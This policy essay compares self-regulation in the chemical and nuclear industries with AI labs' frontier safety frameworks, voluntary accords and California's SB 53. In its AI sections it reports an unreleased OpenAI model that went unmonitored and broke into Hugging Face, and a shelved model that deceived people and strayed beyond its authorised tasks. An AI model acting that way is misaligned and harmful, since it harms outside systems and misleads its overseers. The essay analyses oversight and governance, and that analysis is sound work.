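King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions from individual plants. They had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Comparing total emissions would have been misleading, because plants differ in size and make different things. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit:

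relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Each plant's score was in standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants vary. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants.

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores, with a difference of about 0.045 standard deviations a year. In a separate comparison with the years before 1990, the average non-member's yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and the average member's by about 2. Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members' slower improvement did not mean they were polluting more.

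King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Their data give good reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution, but weaker reason to think it did harm.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tracked 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress.

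Because companies choose whether to join, the programme's effect is hard to measure. If companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join, members would look worse even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant may persuade the company to join, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no other reason to change its emissions.

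This reasoning fails if the company develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. The size of the effect also depends on the sample and the model. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee. Most versions of the analysis showed no change, and some showed an increase of 7% to 9%.

### Joining for cover

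King and Lenox suggest that a programme without checks attracts companies that need protection from criticism. After an accident, a member can point to the codes and say that it followed accepted practice. Careless companies need this protection more than careful ones do, and they get the same protection because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a member's claim is true.

Suppose membership costs $100,000 a year in fees and paperwork, and halves the damage an accident does to a company's reputation, from $10 million to $5 million. A careful company with a 1% yearly chance of an accident gains an average of $50,000 a year (1% × $5 million), so it stays out. A careless company with a 5% chance gains $250,000, so it joins. Insurers of AI agents face the same adverse selection. If an inspector made every member spend another $200,000 a year on safety, the careless company would no longer gain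 enough to join just to protect its reputation.

The membership data partly fit this account. In 1990 members were dirtier than other companies of the same size in the same line of business, though King and Lenox note that members may have reported their emissions more honestly. Members were also larger and better known (judged by which names MBA students recognised), so some probably joined because they had a reputation to protect. But in the following years dirty companies did not rush to join and clean ones did not leave, although the theory might lead one to expect both.

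Adverse selection explains who joins, but not why members would then improve more slowly. King and Lenox attribute the slower improvement to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once something else offers protection. A company under less pressure from neighbours and campaigners can postpone installing an expensive filter for a year or two.

This is a mild form of drift toward minimal compliance. The association did not loosen its codes, and members' emissions fell, but the codes required so little that a company could comply and still do less than its competitors.

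### The programme did better on accidents

The same two researchers found much better results for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership reduced these accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they matched each member with a similar non-member, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

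The larger figure looks doubtful. The estimated reduction in accidents involving process safety or a breach of the codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, almost twice the reduction in all accidents. A subset of accidents cannot fall by more than the total unless other accidents rise, so the estimates must be imprecise. Even the smaller reduction would be worthwhile, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value it at $180 million a year in avoided losses.

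Companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. If this explains the difference, voluntary codes work best where companies already have a motive to follow them and mainly lack knowledge.

### Compulsory certification

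In 2002 the association announced that members would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Certificates last three years. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in reforming the programme.

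To test whether the lack of outside checks had been the problem, economists compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period.

| Study | Plants, 1996 to 2010 | Outcome | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidovic and colleagues (2019) | 821 | Emissions | None that they could detect |
| Li and colleagues (2018) | 1,136 | Probability and severity of accidents | None that they could detect |

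Two studies accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and the results hardly changed. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents. Each used several models with different assumptions, but could still have missed a small benefit.

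One likely reason is that the auditors certify a management system and, as with ISO/IEC 42001, leave the company to set its own targets. Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left certification less to add. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that members no longer had a better accident record than other companies after 1995, perhaps because the others had copied them.

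These results are more discouraging than those of the ISO 14001 studies, in which certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did. Companies chose to get ISO 14001 certificates, whereas Responsible Care members had to get a certificate to stay in the association. Some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may therefore reflect the kind of company that volunteers for an audit, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

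### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities.

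The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that teams of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that visit alone. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched plant staff handle simulated emergencies, and INPO discouraged the inspectors from working through a checklist.

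INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in private and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting was compulsory. It quoted the head of American Electric Power, who always knew how the company's nuclear plant was doing but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

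INPO gave about 40% of sites a 1 and most of the others a 2. It had not given any site a 5 since the late 1980s. Either the plants had improved or the graders had become more lenient, but outsiders cannot tell which from the grades because INPO keeps them secret. INPO argues that staff would be less open with inspectors if the reports became public.

The secrecy has exceptions that give the grades more force. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers property damage and the cost of replacement electricity, received INPO's reports, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). James Ellis, a former head of INPO, includes insurance rates among the reasons the system works (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). On-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission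 (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, also had to read the reports. INPO notifies the NRC if it finds a serious problem at a plant.

Peer pressure sometimes failed without the regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and in 1988 the company's two most senior executives left.

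### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

American nuclear plants became safer on the available measures. According to the NRC, between 1985 and 2007 the average number of unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold, and workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that most unplanned shutdowns begin with an emergency stop of the reactor, which strains the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

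Every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The accident that led to INPO's creation also brought stricter government regulation. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat this change as a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of the NRC's supervision. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to estimate the probability of different accidents, and a study described by the UCLA Anderson Review suggests that this also helped. Operators were gaining experience too, and they had a financial motive to avoid emergency shutdowns. INPO currently estimates that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. The industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance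 in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

There is still some evidence that INPO contributed something beyond the NRC's oversight. In the early 1980s NRC staff accompanied INPO's inspectors and judged their evaluations more comprehensive than the NRC's special inspections of plant management. INPO also examines how a utility's head office is run, which the NRC usually does not. But both INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where by 2002 acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

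INPO probably raised practice above the legal minimum, and the NRC probably made INPO hard to ignore. Nobody has shown more precisely how much each contributed.

### Why the two programmes differed

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | About 180 companies around 2000, making very different products, with most of the industry's firms outside | Every American nuclear utility, 26 of them in 2011 |
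| Inspection | Self-assessment, with a voluntary peer review from 1996 | About 20 people on site every two years |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | A poor grade in front of other chief executives, a report to the insurer and, for serious problems, a report to the NRC |
| Shared fate | A damaged reputation, but customers still needed chemicals | One accident could halt the whole industry |
| State backing | Pollution laws, but no agency enforcing the codes | A regulator that can close any plant |

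The Deepwater Horizon commission judged Responsible Care more favourably than the economists did, citing research suggesting that executives from leading companies had successfully put pressure on laggards. Chemical executives met often but had only each company's account of its own progress to discuss, whereas everyone at INPO's meeting had seen a grade based on an inspection.

King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Certification brought outsiders into Responsible Care, but they were informed only about procedures and had no strong penalty to impose. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the chemical industry's codes had no such regulator behind them. The commission also cites a warning from finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary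 scheme in 2004, then ended it four years later as "fundamentally flawed".

### What other industries could copy

An industry could copy INPO's inspection teams without a change in the law. Hospitals, for example, could lend one another staff to test their sepsis models. Visitors who run the same software would know where to look for problems, and would take ideas back to their own hospitals. Companies could also agree to show the results to their insurers, and to report serious findings to a regulator if one exists. A private meeting of chief executives costs almost nothing, but it is useful only if someone independent has done the grading.

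Inspection on this scale is harder to copy in a large industry. INPO's main inspections covered 66 sites, and each visit took 20 people up to six weeks, which came to at most about 80 person-years of work a year. Responsible Care's members had roughly 750 plants in King and Lenox's data, so inspecting them as thoroughly would have taken about 900 person-years a year. Most chemical plants are simpler than a nuclear reactor and would need less inspection, but they also differ more from one another, so an inspector from a paint factory might be little help at a fertiliser plant.

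Nuclear utilities could share what they learned partly because regulation protected many of them from competition. Companies that compete for customers have more secrets, and competition law limits how far a trade association can punish its members. There are few robotaxi operators and few AI laboratories that sign joint pledges, but the companies in each group compete with one another.

Shared fate is the hardest condition to create. After the Cruise crash in 2023, California suspended only Cruise's permits and Waymo kept operating, even though robotaxis were new and the public was nervous about them. Punishing only the company at fault is fairer, but it gives competitors less reason to police one another.

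The oil industry tried to follow INPO's example after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In 2011 it set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The commission that investigated the spill had advised keeping the two apart.

Even in nuclear power, the conditions that supported INPO are changing. Start-ups are designing small reactors of many kinds, and some do not want to share their designs. INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with them (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Of nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026 (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would supervise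 small commercial reactors.

The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The NRC made a similar choice in 1982, when it cut its special management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing comparable work. That cut was small compared with the roughly 6,000 other inspections the NRC carried out each year. A larger cut would leave INPO with less of the backing that helped it at Peach Bottom, just as companies that have never belonged to it start running reactors.

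## AI laboratories: release rules that companies write and revise themselves

No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so the laboratories that build the most capable models decide for themselves whether to release them. These laboratories also deploy their models, both to the public and in their own research. Since 2023, many of them have published rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

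### How a frontier safety framework works

The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests whether each new model is near the threshold. If a model is, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. These usually include classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without restrictions.

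METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. METR itself proposed the idea in 2023.

Tests often cannot show whether a model has reached a laboratory's threshold for adding safeguards. Suppose a laboratory will add them if its model at least doubles the share of beginners who can complete a difficult biology procedure. The laboratory gives 50 volunteers the model and 50 others only a search engine. Nine people succeed with the model and five without it, a ratio of 1.8. With so few volunteers, the true ratio could be from about 0.65 to 5. A trial ten times as large, with the same success rates, would narrow the range to between 1.3 and 2.5, which still includes the threshold of 2.

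Anthropic (2026) reports this problem with its actual thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Other deployers could copy that rule, because it stops a company from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

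### What the companies changed

Anthropic (2026) has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, the latest in July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, revised it in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. These are the main changes:

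| Company and date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Narrower scope | Terms of service and monitoring can deal with it |
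| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Conditional on rivals | A careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Called a minor revision |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | Adds deceptive models, harmful manipulation and stronger security | Tighter | Staying ahead of emerging risks |
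| Anthropic, February 2026 | Strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Conditional on rivals | If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Tighter | An earlier report of this kind had proved useful |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Must monitor its most capable models during training | Tighter | An unmonitored model had broken into another company |

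More of these changes tightened a rule than loosened one, but they are not equally important, since a new report does not make up for dropping a promise to stop.

The companies also reached opposite conclusions about the same risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Anthropic excluded threats from sophisticated insiders from its security standard, and a year later Google DeepMind strengthened its own protection against insiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the higher standard but calls the new section on governance thin and says that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

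**OpenAI.** Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above "medium risk". The change is smaller than it sounds because the 2023 version of its rules rated a model's risk after safeguards, so a model with a dangerous capability could already count as medium if its safeguards were strong enough.

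The clause about rivals changed more. Fortune reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its rules quietly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

The 2026 changes followed the July attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that apply only at release would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, accepting about 20% more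 computing work to do so. It also paused some training for about two weeks.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

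On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required the company to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Laboratories launch models so often that some policy revisions are likely to fall just before a launch by coincidence. If a company launched a model every eight weeks and revised its policy eight times on random dates, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one revision fell in the eight days before a launch. The content of this revision is more suspicious than its timing, because it relaxed a standard that the next model would soon have to meet.

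### Anthropic's promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

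The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The same commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe.

The promise does not cover the situation in between, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing that its safety measures are strong. The chance that all four do so is 41% (0.8⁴). The promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of close rivals grows.

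Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will continue, and the world may end up less safe. But every laboratory can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop. American courts rejected similar reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tug owner pointed out that other tugs had no radios either.

The comparison fits some AI risks better than others. A radio would have saved the barges whatever other owners did. Refusing to help someone build a weapon achieves less if a competitor's model will help them. But if a laboratory's own agents might break into other companies' computers, keeping them switched off prevents that harm whatever competitors do. A clause about rivals is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for accidents, but Anthropic's policy does not distinguish between them.

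Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues that it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

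Some later revisions strengthened outside checks. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able since April 2026 to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. Another revision that month confirmed that Anthropic could still pause development even when the policy did not require it.

### Scores for keeping promises

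In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Another nine companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

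OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero may mean only that a company publishes nothing, as with New York's missing hiring audits. The researchers could score only what was public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form others can verify.

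Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Most laboratories had set thresholds for what a model can do but had not stated numerically how much risk they would accept, which was one of the most common gaps.

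In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The grades depend on the judgement of the institute's experts, and its campaigning gives it an interest in the result. However, its findings are broadly consistent with those of the other two studies.

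The three scores measure different things, so they cannot show whether companies became better or worse at keeping promises. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same rubric to the same companies every year.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. News reports call it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have:

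- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find

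The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The agreement's text does not specify who the auditors will be, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It apparently sets no level of risk at which a model fails, so two laboratories with very different limits could both pass, like the two banks with the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In July, officials had discussed benchmarks and timelines for releasing models, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), but the published accounts of the agreement mention neither.

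The agreement has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that signed it and then misled customers about its audits might still face a deception claim, and the FTC is already examining Anthropic and OpenAI.

Supporters see the agreement as a useful beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump on AI, argued that it was better than an international agreement he did not expect to happen. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text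 of the agreement allows for the measures to be made law later.

Critics of the agreement mainly question its independence. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out that the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the agreement vague. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and less pressure to race would reduce the risks.

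Graylin's objection is probably the most serious, because Gujarat's pollution auditors reported much more truthfully once factories no longer chose or paid them. The six companies could pay into a common fund that assigned the auditors without waiting for Congress, but they would still lack a regulator like the one that backs the nuclear industry's inspectors.

Two of the signatories have since given outsiders more access than the agreement seems to require. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes that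 the law require them. An assessor who sees the tests as they happen can notice a change to a limit that a yearly auditor might miss.

### Where California makes a framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own published rule breaks the law, even if nobody relied on the rule. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

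But the act does not set the thresholds. A company can change its framework, but if the change is significant, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A laboratory that expects to breach a limit could rewrite the limit first. It would then have to explain the change publicly, which is more than the NIST framework or the Joint Commitment requires.

Laboratories have also written separate documents to explain how they comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that covers requirements in California and the European Union. The company said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. California's attorney general can clearly enforce the documents written for the state's act, but probably has less power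 over the more ambitious promises that companies make elsewhere. The act does forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks, and that ban might cover some of those promises.

### A shelved model and three dismissals

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

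OpenAI held back a nearly finished product without an order from a regulator, which is good evidence that self-set limits can stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month and cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it made the decision. Its models had broken into outside systems that summer, and Basu describes a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. If that report is right, the company had a safety process that its managers ignored, which is decoupling. Outsiders also cannot see the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so they do not know whether earlier models would have passed it.

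Anthropic also postponed a model. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson describes a delay to the release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy that day, but the rise suggests that delaying a model for safety does not always cost a company money.

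On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

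It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. A laboratory needs to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker, and outside evaluators need staff who will tell them about problems. The three researchers said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, OpenAI's checks could weaken without any change to its written framework.

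California's act protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include a section on discussions with employees. If those rules state clearly what an employee may say, they may be more useful to staff than the law.

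### Drift or learning?

OpenAI's monitoring requirement is a clear case of learning from an incident, although it came only after a model had attacked another company. Google DeepMind's revisions mostly extended its rules to more risks and added safeguards, but its published reasons are too general to show what prompted the changes.

Anthropic's insider exclusion suggests drift, because the company relaxed a standard that its next launch depended on. The longer interval between tests is harder to classify. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, then doubled the interval. It argued the extra time would produce better tests, which is plausible, but a company that wanted less testing could have given the same reason.

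The February 2026 rewrite looks more like drift than learning. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, but that does not justify making its promise depend on competitors. The company cited competition and a political climate hostile to regulation, neither of which makes a model less dangerous. It was open about the change and added new reports, but it gave up a commitment before reaching the capability levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

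Anthropic publishes more of the record needed to judge such changes than most deployers do. It keeps old versions of its policy online and marks the differences between many of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists past safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an automated system at least as good at getting past Anthropic's safeguards as the outsiders the company pays to try. Anthropic says it succeeded in October 2026. The company has also promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. Its next deadline is 15 January 2027, when it plans to have a policy on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

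This record does not show what a revision allowed the company to do. A laboratory could show this by judging its next few models under both the old and new rules and publishing both results. If the new rules allowed models that the old ones would have blocked, the company would have to explain what evidence had changed. Critics would have less reason to worry if the results were the same.

The laboratory would also need to record when it received each test result, who proposed the revision and which launches were waiting for it. Some of this is commercially sensitive, but embedded assessors could read it and publish a short finding. They should also see the models that only just passed, because a company that shelves one model a year may have approved five others by a narrow margin.
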